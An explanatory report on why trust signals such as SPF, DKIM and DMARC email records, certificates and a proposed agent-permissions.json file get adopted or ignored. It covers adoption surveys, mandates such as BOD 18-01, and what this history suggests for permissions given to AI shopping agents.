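# Why machine-readable trust signals get adopted or ignored, and what this means for AI agent permissions

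## What is a machine-readable trust signal?

A machine-readable trust signal is a statement about who a party is or what it may do, in a form that software can read and act on. When an email arrives, the receiving server can look up a list of the machines that may send mail for the sender's domain. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate that ties the connection to the bank's domain name. Many sites keep a robots.txt file, a plain text list of pages that search crawlers should not visit. Every such signal has a publisher, who issues it, and a checker, who reads it and decides what to do.

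Engineers are now proposing signals of this sort for AI agents, programs that take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out by searching, filling in forms and paying. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reported in October that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that already had the means to pay. A site that cannot tell a customer's shopping assistant from a scraper has to turn both away or let both in. Signals could let sites tell them apart, if both sites and agents adopt them. The record for agents is too short to show whether such signals will spread or be obeyed, but for email and the web, researchers have years of measurements of which signals publishers adopted, which ones checkers obeyed and which ones criminals faked.

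### Identity and permission

An identity signal names the operator of a server, site or agent, while a permission signal states what a party may do. The two are easy to confuse because a staff badge often does both jobs at an office door, but software has to keep them separate. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, Heather Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. An agent can also show that it has authority for an action without revealing who granted it.

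An agent's "identity" can mean several different facts. If an agent starts a second agent to do part of a job, a website might want to know the company that runs them, the program, the particular running copy, or the person who set the job. Which of these it needs depends on the purpose. Settling who pays for a mistaken purchase requires a good deal of this information, while serving pages in a handier format requires almost none. Flanagan worries that sites will collect all of it regardless. An agent's request can expose a person's aims as well as their clicks, for example when they ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer does not know about. A stable identifier would let different services link such requests.

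*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access, and that it should declare whom it represents, at what scale and for what purpose, instead of proving its full identity. This seems about right for reading a catalogue, where little can go wrong, but it is weak for spending money, because a dishonest operator can easily write the same declaration as an honest one.

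Standards bodies also keep the questions separate. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, covers authentication (checking a claim about who someone is) under one heading and authorization and delegation (settling what they may do, and on whose behalf) under another. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, make the same division in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and list as an open question how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action. Their planned project begins with agents inside companies and leaves the harder case, agents from untrusted sources visiting public websites, for later.

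### Flags and signed signals

Signals also differ in how hard they are to fake. A flag is an unsigned signal, such as a text file, that anyone can write, copy or ignore. A signed signal carries a digital signature that a checker can verify.

The signature depends on a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers, or sets of numbers, that belong to one owner. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the procedure. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, software first computes a digest, a short number that in practice changes whenever the message changes. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. A checker recomputes the digest and uses the public key to test it against the signature.

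A toy version of RSA, one of the algorithms in the standard, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is the number 7. To sign a message whose digest is 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the digest. If somebody alters the message so that its digest becomes 5, the two numbers no longer match. With numbers this small a forger can find the 7 by trial and error, so real keys replace the 33 with a number of more than 600 digits.

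A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed this exact message, but not who the holder is. In NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate ties the key to a name. It contains a public key and its owner's name, and a certification authority, a third party that checkers already trust, signs it. The keys, certificates and authorities make up a public-key infrastructure, or PKI.

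The Domain Name System (DNS) offers another way to tie a statement to a name. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) notes that DNS has no single definition, but describes it partly as a naming scheme and partly as a distributed database of names and their properties. In practice it works as the internet's public directory. Whoever controls a domain such as example.com can attach records to it that any computer can look up. Some records give the address of a web server. Others are trust signals, such as DMARC, in which a domain's owner states what mail providers should do with messages that fail certain checks. An owner can also put a public key in the DNS, so that a signature matching the key can be traced to the domain. The signature proves control of the domain, but not that the people who control it are trustworthy, since anyone can register a domain.

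Publishers can also put a signal in a file at a fixed web address. *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (Nottingham, 2019) reserves the path "/.well-known/" on every website for such files, so that software knows where to look without searching the site. The standard warns that clients should not expect to find a file there. It also warns that anyone who can write to that folder can make statements on behalf of the whole site, possibly without the administrator noticing, since some operating systems hide folders whose names begin with a dot. Even an unsigned file therefore shows that its author had access to the web server, which links it to the shop or bank it describes in a way that a copy on another server would not.

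### Four steps between a signal and an effect

A signal changes nothing by existing. Four things have to happen, in order:

1. Publishing: someone writes the signal and puts it where software can find it.
2. Checking: the other party's software fetches the signal and, if it carries a signature, tests it.
3. Acting: the checker behaves differently because of the result, for example by refusing a request or asking a person first.
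4. Mattering: the checker's action saves or costs the publisher something.

Whether a signal matters to its publisher explains much of the publisher's conduct. If no mail provider applies a domain owner's policy, the owner gains nothing from writing it and has no reason to fix it when it breaks. Enforcement, meaning a real consequence when a signal is missing, invalid or disobeyed, makes acting on a signal matter to the publisher.

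An adoption rate is the share of a population that publishes a signal. It measures only publishing, and it depends heavily on which population is counted. If 5,000 online shops publish a certain file and all of them are among the 10,000 largest shops, the adoption rate is 50% in that group but 0.05% among ten million shops of every size. Press releases are likely to quote the higher figure. A rate also needs a date, because a signal can spread quickly after one big company starts to require it.

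Even an accurate figure of 50% can overstate the effect. In an invented example, half of all purchases by agents happen at shops with the file, the agents behind 40% of those purchases read it, and 90% of the agents that read it obey. If these shares are independent, the file governs 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18% of purchases. The result can't exceed the smallest of the three shares. Here, even if every shop published the file, it would govern only 36% of purchases if the other two shares stayed the same.

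### A shop that lets agents search but not buy alone

Take a shop that welcomes agents in its catalogue and wants the customer's approval before any purchase. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, proposed a format that fits, a file called agent-permissions.json. One of their own examples is close to the shop's rule: a travel assistant may check which seats are free but should not confirm or pay for a booking without human approval. The shop's file could look like this:

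```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "author": "Example Shop"
  },
  "strict": false,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "form#search", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#place-order", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "form#checkout", "allowed": true,
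      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Place an order without the customer's approval." }
  ]
}
```

Each rule names an action and the part of the page it applies to. The "human_in_the_loop" setting requires explicit confirmation from a person. Because "strict" is false, agents may do anything the file does not mention, so the search rule only spells out what they could do anyway. The purchase needs two rules, since an agent might press the order button or submit the checkout form directly. The guideline at the end, in ordinary English, covers any other way to make the purchase. The format is not yet settled, and the technical schema in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* and the paper differ on which fields are required. The file above includes all of them.

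The shop can publish the file in a few minutes by saving it in its "/.well-known/" folder. The address has no official standing yet. IANA's registry of such addresses, *Well-Known URIs* (2010), did not list agent-permissions.json when it was updated on 7 October 2026, though it did list agent-card.json, a file in which an operator advertises what an agent can do.

The shop has no control over the checking step, because nothing compels the agent's software to request the file. The working group calls the file "advisory and non-binding". Marro and colleagues expect the makers of popular agent software to build the check in, so that ignoring the file would take deliberate effort. This is plausible because makers of search crawlers did much the same with robots.txt, but they only "suspect" that many agents would comply.

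If the software does check the file, it can easily apply the two purchase rules. The program that drives the agent's browser compares each click with the file before the click reaches the page, and it stops at the order button to ask the customer. The guideline in English is less dependable because it goes into the instructions of the language model that steers the agent, and the model may not follow it.

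The plain file has a problem at the mattering step. The shop would benefit if approvals reduced mistaken orders and refunds, but it cannot tell whether a customer approved an order, because approved orders and those the agent placed by itself arrive as the same form submission. The file therefore gives the shop no way to favour agents that obey the rule or refuse those that don't. Signing the file would not help, because a signature would prove only that the shop wrote the rule, which nobody doubts.

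Signatures help when they come from the agent's side, because the shop can then check them. For example, the agent's operator can sign each request, as the IETF's draft protocol Web Bot Auth provides. The shop can look up the operator's public key and learn which company runs the agent. It can then limit or ban that company's agents, and it knows where to send a complaint. It still does not know whether this customer approved this purchase or whether the agent is working properly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about decentralised identifiers, a form of digital identity that does not depend on any single platform. They do not verify that an agent has legal authority to act, or that it has not been modified since it received its credentials.

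Suppose next that the customer signs a record of what the agent may do, such as buying one pair of running shoes for up to £90 before Friday. The shop can compare the order with the record and refuse a pair at £120. If the customer later denies having agreed, the shop has evidence. But the signature only shows that somebody used the customer's key, so the shop also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the account holder. The signature also doesn't show that the customer understood the terms, or that the agent picked the right shoes within them.

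Because a hijacked agent will not keep to its permission, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, adds the service's own limits to the two signature checks. The service caps spending and asks the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible. Loosemore's rule for requests from agents is to refuse any that are unsigned. This works on a channel that the shop builds for agents, but other parts of the briefing make plain that it does not work on the ordinary checkout page. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser may send the same cookies and device details that the customer would. People shopping for themselves do not sign their requests either, so a shop that refused every unsigned order there would turn away its human customers along with the agents.

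## How does email authentication work, and how far has it spread?

Like the shop that cannot refuse unsigned orders, mail servers at first could not refuse mail that lacked proof of origin. When engineers introduced the oldest of today's sender checks in 2003, genuine mail carried no such proof, so a server that refused all unproven mail would have rejected it along with the forgeries. Domain owners have since begun publishing three kinds of record that let a receiving server check where a message came from. Publishing them was voluntary for most of that time, and researchers have counted them for more than a decade.

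### Why anyone can forge a sender address

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982 and had no way to verify a sender. A message carries two sender addresses, much as a letter can have one on the envelope and another on the letterhead. The sending server gives the envelope address in a command called MAIL FROM, and failed-delivery reports go to that address. The letterhead address is the From line, which the mail program shows to the reader.

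The sender's software fills in both addresses, so anyone who runs a mail server can put a bank's address in either. To do this, attackers usually set up their own server and connect it directly to the victim's mail provider (Hu and Wang, 2018, *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*).

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner lists in the DNS the machines that may send its mail. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, give this example:

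```
v=spf1 +mx a:puffin.example.com/28 -all
```

The term "+mx" authorises the servers that receive the domain's mail. The next term authorises a block of 16 network addresses around the machine puffin, and "-all" means that every other machine fails the check. Many owners write "~all" instead, a "soft fail" that marks other machines as doubtful without ruling them out. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up that domain's record and checks whether it authorises the connecting machine.

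Owners can also include another company's list in their own, such as a newsletter service's. SPF allows ten DNS lookups per check, and a record that needs more produces an error and authenticates nothing. *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) found this fault in 2.6% of SPF records among the 100,000 most popular domains. Overly broad lists are a more common problem. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains let more than 100,000 IP addresses send their mail.

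Even a correct SPF record leaves two gaps. SPF doesn't check the From line, so a forger can put a bank's domain there and still pass by using their own domain as the envelope sender. Genuine messages also fail the check when they are forwarded, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs a digest of the message body together with chosen header lines. It adds this digital signature to the message, along with the signing domain and a "selector", which lets one domain use several keys. The receiving server combines the selector and domain into a DNS name such as s1._domainkey.example.com, fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. A forwarded message normally still passes if nobody has altered it.

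However, a forger can leave the signature out. Tatang, Zettl and Holz (2021), in *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication*, point out that the receiver then cannot tell that the domain normally signs its mail. The forger can also sign with their own domain, which gives a valid signature from the wrong party.

DMARC closes these gaps by tying both checks to the From line. The current specification is Herr and Levine (2026), *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that aligns with the domain in the From line. Under relaxed alignment, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, as news.example.com and example.com do, while strict alignment requires them to be identical. Nearly all domain owners find the relaxed form sufficient.

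The owner's DMARC record also contains a policy for messages that fail. The owner can choose "none" to state no preference, "quarantine" to mark such mail as suspicious, or "reject" to declare that it is not a valid use of the domain. The owner can also add an address for reports, and participating receivers send it a summary, usually daily, of the mail they saw under the domain's name. Large organisations often forget a server or an outside mailing company when they set up SPF and DKIM, and the reports help them find it.

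DMARC's designers rejected S/MIME, a standard for signing mail between individual people, partly because it needs a public-key infrastructure, which they called a "showstopper" in many cases. DMARC instead authenticates only the domain and uses the DNS, which every domain owner already has.

### A genuine message and a forged one

Suppose a bank owns example.com and publishes these records (the key is shortened):

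```
mail.example.com            TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
s1._domainkey.example.com   TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
_dmarc.example.com          TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
                                  rua=mailto:dmarc-feedback@example.com"
```

A careful forger owns example.net and has set up SPF and DKIM for it. The bank and the forger each email the same customer.

| | Genuine message | Forged message |
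|---|---|---|
| Connecting machine | 192.0.2.10 | 198.51.100.7 |
| Envelope address | bounces@mail.example.com | bounces@example.net |
| From line | alerts@example.com | alerts@example.com |
| Domain in the DKIM signature | example.com | example.net |
| SPF result | pass, for mail.example.com | pass, for example.net |
| DKIM result | pass, for example.com | pass, for example.net |
| Aligned with the From line? | yes, both | no, neither |
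| DMARC result | pass | fail |

For the genuine message, the customer's mail server finds 192.0.2.10 in the SPF record and verifies the signature with the bank's public key. It then looks up the DMARC record for example.com and compares the domain in the From line with the domains used in those two checks. DMARC requires only one of the checks to pass with a domain that aligns with the From line. If the message had been forwarded from the customer's old university address, SPF would fail but the signature would probably still be valid.

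The forged message also passes SPF and DKIM, because the forger has set up both correctly for their own domain, example.net. A server that checked only for the word "pass" would accept it. Under DMARC neither result counts, because example.net doesn't match the domain in the address the reader sees. The server can then refuse the message with a reply such as "550 5.7.1 Email rejected per DMARC policy for example.com", but Herr and Levine leave the final handling of every message to the receiver.

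If the forger instead registers a domain that looks like the bank's and publishes all three records for it, the mail passes every check. Herr and Levine write that DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or false display names, such as "Example Bank" in front of an unrelated address.

### The adoption curve

Most surveys count DNS records for a list of popular websites. Early surveys used the Alexa ranking, and later ones mostly use Tranco, which researchers built by averaging several rankings over 30 days so that the list changes less from day to day. The most recent count for a full million domains comes from *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026). Berezin works for a marketing company, but the data come from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch internet organisations.

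| Date | Population | SPF | DMARC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexa top million | 37% | | earlier study, in Czybik and colleagues |
| 2015 | Alexa top million | 40% | 1.1% | earlier study, in Hu and Wang |
| January 2018 | Alexa top million | 44.9% | 5.1% | Hu and Wang |
| December 2018 to May 2020 | 2.04 million domains from three top-million lists | about 50% | about 11% | Tatang and colleagues |
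| January to May 2023 | Tranco top million | 60.2% | | Czybik and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Tranco top million | about 62% | 45.8% | Berezin |

The July 2026 row represents about 618,000 domains with SPF and 458,467 with DMARC, although fewer than half of those DMARC records specify that receivers should act on failures. SPF adoption rose slowly over the whole period. DMARC barely existed in 2015, and most of its growth came after 2020. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) helps date the rise because the vendor has used the same population size throughout. Among the top 1.8 million domains, DMARC adoption went from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. The steep rise between 2023 and 2025 coincides with the rules for bulk senders that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024, and Berezin also sees a step in the daily data at that point.

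Small differences between the rows are weak evidence of change, because the studies use different rankings and different rules for what counts as a record. In January 2018, Hu and Wang found an SPF record at 49.2% of domains but a valid one at only 44.9%. Tatang and colleagues' figure of about 50% seems to include invalid records, so SPF adoption may hardly have grown between the two studies.

The table has no column for DKIM because nobody can count its adoption properly. A researcher needs the selector to find a domain's key, and selectors appear only in email messages. Tatang and colleagues identified common patterns in the selectors from about a million archived emails, then tried 3,498 guesses on every domain. They found keys at almost 13% of domains, which is a minimum, and all three mechanisms at about 3%.

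### Why the 2026 surveys disagree

Surveys from 2026 put DMARC adoption between 30% and just over 70%. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found 30.4% adoption among 5.5 million domains in February. EasyDMARC found 52.1% among 1.8 million domains, and Chenard found 58.1% among 99,310 in August. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), an academic study of 129 organisations, found in March that 29% had no DMARC record, so 71% had one.

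Popularity explains most of the variation in adoption rates. Chenard found DMARC at 72.3% of the thousand most popular domains but only 47.3% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000, so longer lists give lower averages. Three of the counts fit this pattern. Chenard found 57,691 domains publishing DMARC records in the top 100,000, and Berezin found 458,467 in the top million, which implies a rate of about 45% for the other 900,000. DMARCguard found 1,670,975 in the whole Tranco list, which implies about 27% for domains below the top million. These estimates are rough because the scans took place months apart, but the rate falls at each step, as expected.

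EasyDMARC (2026) reported in a press release that 937,931 of 1.8 million domains publish DMARC, which does not fit the data for the first million. If the 1.8 million were the top of the same ranking, about 60% of the remaining 800,000 domains would have to publish DMARC, a higher rate than in the first million. The company probably used a different list or different counting rules. Its series is still useful for the trend, because any such difference would affect every year in much the same way, but its level is a poor guide to the web as a whole.

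Measured adoption also depends heavily on whether the domains in the sample handle mail. Many popular domains serve only web pages or advertising. When Chenard left out domains without a mail server, DMARC adoption in the same sample rose from 58.1% to 74.1%. That is close to the French figure, as expected, since the French sample consists of working organisations that presumably all use email. Domains that never send mail still need a policy, though. Hu and Wang give the example of office.com, which had no mail server in 2018 but would have made a convincing sender address for tricking Microsoft Office users.

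EasyDMARC, DMARCguard and Chenard's company, Palisade, all work in email authentication and benefit when the gap looks alarming. Chenard's figures are the easiest to check because Palisade published the exact list of domains, the method and the aggregated data. The academic studies and Berezin's count from OpenINTEL data are a better guide to adoption among popular domains. They show a little under half using DMARC and a little over 60% using SPF.

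### How many mail servers check

These figures cover only publishing. Checking is much harder to measure because outsiders can't see what a mail server does with a message.

Deccio, Yadav and colleagues worked around this in *Measuring Email Sender Validation in the Wild* (2021). In October 2020 they had to warn network administrators around the world about a security flaw, and they sent each recipient domain its warning from a different sender domain. They ran the DNS server that held the records for all the sender domains, so when a recipient's mail server looked up a record, they could identify the recipient domain from the name in the query.

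Of the 26,695 domains that received the warning, 85% looked up the SPF record, 82% the DKIM key and 54% the DMARC policy. Just over half (53%) looked up all three, and 17% looked up none. Popular domains looked up the DMARC policy more often, with 79% of the 87 recipients in the Alexa top thousand doing so.

The test could not show how servers that looked up the SPF record would treat a forgery, because all the warnings were genuine and were supposed to pass. About 3% of the domains that fetched the record never made the further query they needed to reach a result. The sample was also made up of addresses for network administrators, who may run better mail servers than most people.

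The result also depends heavily on the method. In 2021 the same researchers contacted the servers again but disconnected just before sending a message, to avoid delivering unwanted mail. Only 51% of nearly the same domains checked SPF. In a different sample of 22,548 domains to which their university had recently sent mail, 13% did. Part of the gap arises because about 17% of the domains in the first test looked up SPF only after accepting the message. The later tests also used guessed recipients such as "john.smith", and some servers may have stopped processing before they reached the check. I would take the 85% as the better estimate for real mail, though it describes willing recipients in 2020.

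Newer evidence is indirect. Berezin found that in July 2026 Google and Microsoft received the mail for 38.6% of the top-million domains that have mail servers. Their consumer services, Gmail and Hotmail, both looked up all three records in the 2020 test. If the companies treat business customers' mail the same way, more than a third of these domains get all three checks without their owners doing anything.

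Counting domains also understates how much of large providers' incoming mail SPF covers, because the domains that send most of the world's mail adopted it long before the rest. Deccio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google could validate 92% of its incoming messages with SPF in 2015, when only about 40% of the top million domains published an SPF record.

### Does the mail host make a difference?

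Domain owners have been moving their email to large companies. Among popular domains with mail servers, the share running their own fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, according to Berezin. If moving to a professional host also meant getting DMARC, adoption would rise as owners moved.

Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, compared DMARC adoption among domains grouped by the company that receives their mail. Popular domains adopt DMARC more often regardless of host, so Chenard adjusted the groups to have the same mix of popularity ranks. After this adjustment, 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 published DMARC, compared with 80.6% of those using Google Workspace. The rate was 94.7% for domains behind an email security gateway, a service that filters mail before it reaches the mailbox.

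The fairer baseline for these figures is the 74.1% for domains that handle mail; the 58.1% for all domains makes the leads look much larger. Microsoft's customers are about 15 points above that 74.1% and Google's about 6. Chenard warns that the differences do not show that the host causes adoption. The owner has to publish the record whichever company runs the mailboxes, and a firm that pays for a security gateway probably also pays somebody to look after its domain. I suspect this explains most of the gateway group's lead.

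### DMARC joins the Standards Track

DMARC spread without being a formal internet standard. A group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal developed it, and the original 2015 specification appeared in the IETF's document series for information only. In May 2026 the IETF replaced that specification with RFC 9989, by Herr and Levine, which has the consensus of the IETF community and is a Proposed Standard.

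Nothing changes for most domain owners. Records still begin with "v=DMARC1", and a basic record from 2015 still works. The largest technical change is in how receivers decide which domains belong to the same organisation. Receivers used to consult a list of public suffixes such as .com and .co.uk, but the old specification did not require any particular list, so two receivers could disagree. Now they look for DMARC records in the DNS, one level at a time. For mail from a.mail.example.com, a receiver checks that name, then mail.example.com, example.com and com, and normally treats the highest name with a record as the organisation's domain. A limit of eight queries stops attackers from wasting a receiver's time with very long names.

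Herr and Levine also removed the "pct" setting, which let an owner ask receivers to apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages, such as 20%. Receivers had applied it inaccurately at every value except 0 and 100. They replaced it with a simple test switch. The working group also discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree.

The text on "reject" policies is blunter than before. Mailing lists often alter messages, which breaks the DKIM signature, and send them from their own servers, which breaks SPF. A genuine post can therefore fail DMARC. For this reason, domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject", and receivers must not refuse a message solely because of that policy. Without other evidence, they should treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. A server that followed this advice would look for further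 signs of fraud before refusing the forged bank message above. Herr and Levine doubt that many servers will follow it, writing that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

*DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*, by SIDN, the registry for the Netherlands' .nl domains, argues that the new status might persuade some organisations that had been waiting for a formal standard. SIDN also rewards registrars, the companies that sell and host domains, for setting up such standards on their customers' domains. The rewards seem more likely to matter, because registrars can configure thousands of domains at once and DMARC had already reached almost half of the top million without formal status. Berezin's snapshot came only two months after the new text, too early to show an effect.

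## Why do so many domains publish an email policy that blocks nothing?

A DMARC record blocks forged mail only if the domain's owner asks for that, and most owners don't. Berezin found that 458,467 of the top million domains published a record in July 2026, and that 46.9% of those had an enforcing policy, which asks receivers to quarantine or reject every message that fails the checks. That is about 215,000 domains, or 21.5% of the million. Most of the other publishers asked receivers to do nothing.

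The most common record is the bare minimum, "v=DMARC1; p=none;". Berezin found it at 58,064 domains, and at another 32,682 without the final semicolon. Together they are a fifth of all publishers. The record gives the domain owner no protection, and because it contains no address for reports, the owner isn't told who else is sending mail under the domain's name.

Enforcement has become more common since January 2018, when Hu and Wang found an enforcing policy at 11,060 of the top million domains, about 22% of those with a valid DMARC record. The number of enforcing domains has since grown about nineteenfold, and their share of domains with a DMARC record has doubled. The share seems to have stopped rising lately. Berezin found that it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July count, though about 4,300 new records with "p=none" would be enough to cause that fall without any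 owner weakening a policy.

### What an owner risks by enforcing

A strict policy can block real mail as well as forgeries, since forwarded messages and mailing-list posts can fail DMARC. With "p=none" these messages normally arrive anyway, but with "p=reject" the receiving server may refuse them.

A university might send 200,000 messages a month, with 1% passing through mailing lists or a newsletter service that nobody remembered to authorise. If it switches its policy to "reject", up to 2,000 genuine messages a month could disappear, and the people who sent them will complain to the IT department. The forgeries the policy stops would mostly have gone to people outside the university, so hardly anyone inside would notice the benefit.

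Owners can reduce the risk by publishing "p=none" with a reporting address and fixing the problems the reports reveal before tightening the policy. This takes time that small operators may not have. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for a handful of family domains, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Google already sent much of the family's mail to spam. He feared that "quarantine" would make things worse and had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that free software could process them after an evening's setup, and suggested applying the policy to 25% of failing mail at first. But the revised DMARC standard had already dropped the percentage setting, so owners can no longer rely on it.

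### Nine administrators on why they held back

For *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2018) wrote to the email administrators of the 4,000 most popular domains. Nine took part, seven by answering open questions online and two in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Eight worked for universities, advertising services, a payment company, a web host and an online community, and one did not disclose the type of employer.

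The researchers also tested the mail systems of the other eight. Seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records of their own. A university administrator explained that publishing SPF mainly protects the customers of other mail services, and said "I am not motivated to set up SPF". The same administrator wanted everyone who wrote to the university to have set it up.

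Another administrator, in a university department that published neither record, was waiting for others to adopt the standards first. Too few had, so "it's not worth for me to set it up". Waiting was sensible if the worry was that the industry might settle on something else, but less so if it was that DMARC would not work yet. A domain's policy takes effect as soon as the large mail providers apply it, however few other domains publish one.

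The practical complaints were mostly about finding every legitimate sender. In a large university, departments buy email marketing tools without telling the central IT staff, who would have to track them all down before enforcing a policy. One administrator said that domain owners fear losing mail because they have forgotten something. Another had little control over the organisation's DNS. DKIM also put some off, because a server can invalidate a message's signature just by rewrapping its lines. One participant thought the difficulty was exaggerated and that many people did not realise how easy DMARC was to deploy.

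Nine volunteers out of 4,000 can show which reasons exist but not how common they are. Most of the questions were about adopting the standards at all, and about 5% of popular domains had DMARC that year. The department that was waiting for others to adopt the standards would have much less reason to wait now. The concern about losing mail still applies, because forwarding and mailing lists still cause the same failures.

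### What owners do after publishing

The usual advice is for owners to move from "none" to a stricter policy over time. To test whether they do, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026, *From Matrix to Metrics*) scanned the same 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025.

The table groups valid DMARC records by what a receiver should do with forged mail and whether the domain owner gets reports. Each figure is a share of the valid records on 1 April 2025, when 55% of the domains had one.

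| What the policy asks for | No reports | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for the domain or its subdomains | 15.5% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Action on only some failing mail | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Mark all failing mail as suspicious, at least | 3.3% | 17.0% | 20.3% |
| Reject all failing mail | 2.9% | 23.8% | 26.7% |

The matrix is stricter than a simple count of policies. An owner can set "reject" for example.com but "none" for its subdomains, which lets a forger write from an invented address at support.example.com. Of the 100,000 domains, 16.1% had a record with "p=reject", but only 14.7% asked receivers to reject everything.

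Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none" plus reports and finishing with "reject" plus reports. Few domains did so. Over the eight months, 89.3% of all domains, including those with no record, stayed in the same category. Of the 19,625 that were at the recommended starting point in April, 968 had reached "reject" plus reports by December and another 1,257 had got as far as quarantining all failing mail, together 11% of the group. At that pace, half the group would still be at the starting point after nearly four years.

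New publishers also tended to choose weak policies. Of the 4,069 domains that had no record in April and published one during the study, 63% started with a policy that requests no action. Half of those gave no reporting address, so they had no way to find out when it would be safe to enforce. Länge and colleagues say the only advantage of such a record is that it may satisfy the large mailbox providers, which require bulk senders to have one. In 2026, Chenard examined 99,300 popular domains and found that over 20% of those with a record gave no address for summary reports.

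Some owners adopted a stricter policy and then removed it. The scans recorded 185 domains that went from no record to "quarantine" with reports and back to no record, and 159 that did the same with "reject". Länge and colleagues suspect that too much genuine mail was failing. This is plausible, but they also counted unreachable domains as having no record, so DNS faults may explain some of these apparent removals.

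Mistakes explain very little of the problem. Only 625 records, 1.1% of the total in April, were invalid, while half of all publishers had a valid record that blocked nothing. The largest group of invalid records, 202, had a faulty reporting address, usually because the owner had left out "mailto:". Another 162 broke the syntax, often with commas or spaces where the standard requires semicolons, and 122 sent reports to a domain with no working mail server. Eleven had a misspelt or impossible policy such as "non" or "reject/quarantine". The checker stopped at the first fault in each record, so it may have missed others. Free online tools catch most of these errors.

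### A mandate to reject and a mandate to publish

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to set their email policies to "reject". The order, *BOD 18-01*, treats "p=none" as a temporary setting because it does nothing to delay or stop forged mail. The order does not apply to national security systems or to some defence and intelligence systems.

Six years later, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced Google's rules for bulk senders, and Yahoo adopted similar ones. Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three companies accept "p=none", although Microsoft recommends "reject", and all three recommend reports but don't require them. The table compares the federal order with the current terms in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

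| | Federal directive | Google's bulk-sender rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Civilian executive agencies | Domains that send about 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts |
| First deadline | "p=none" or stricter, by 15 January 2018 | "p=none" or stricter, from February 2024 |
| Final policy | "reject" for all failing mail, by 16 October 2018 | No stricter policy required |
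| Reports | Required | Recommended |
| Follow-up | Progress reports every 30 days and DHS scans | Error codes, spam folder, refusal, or loss of delivery support |

The directive had a large effect. Agari's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) counted 851 of 1,144 federal domains (74%) at "reject" on 15 October 2018, up from under 10% a year earlier. Valimail (2018), which like Agari sells email security, put compliance on the same day at 57%, up from 4%. The companies also disagreed about how many domains had any DMARC record (85% and 75%), so they probably counted different sets of domains. Both still found a rise of more than 50 percentage points in a year. The general trend can't explain that rise, since only 0.6% of the top million domains were at "reject" in January 2018.

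Agari's total includes 65 domains that belong to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, none of which had reached "reject". Without them the rate rises to 79%. But an agency can set "reject" without risk on a domain that sends no mail, and Agari did not report how many of the 851 were of this kind. Of the 278 domains that had no record or only "p=none", just 28 sent no mail, so the domains that missed the deadline were mostly those where a strict policy could have lost real messages.

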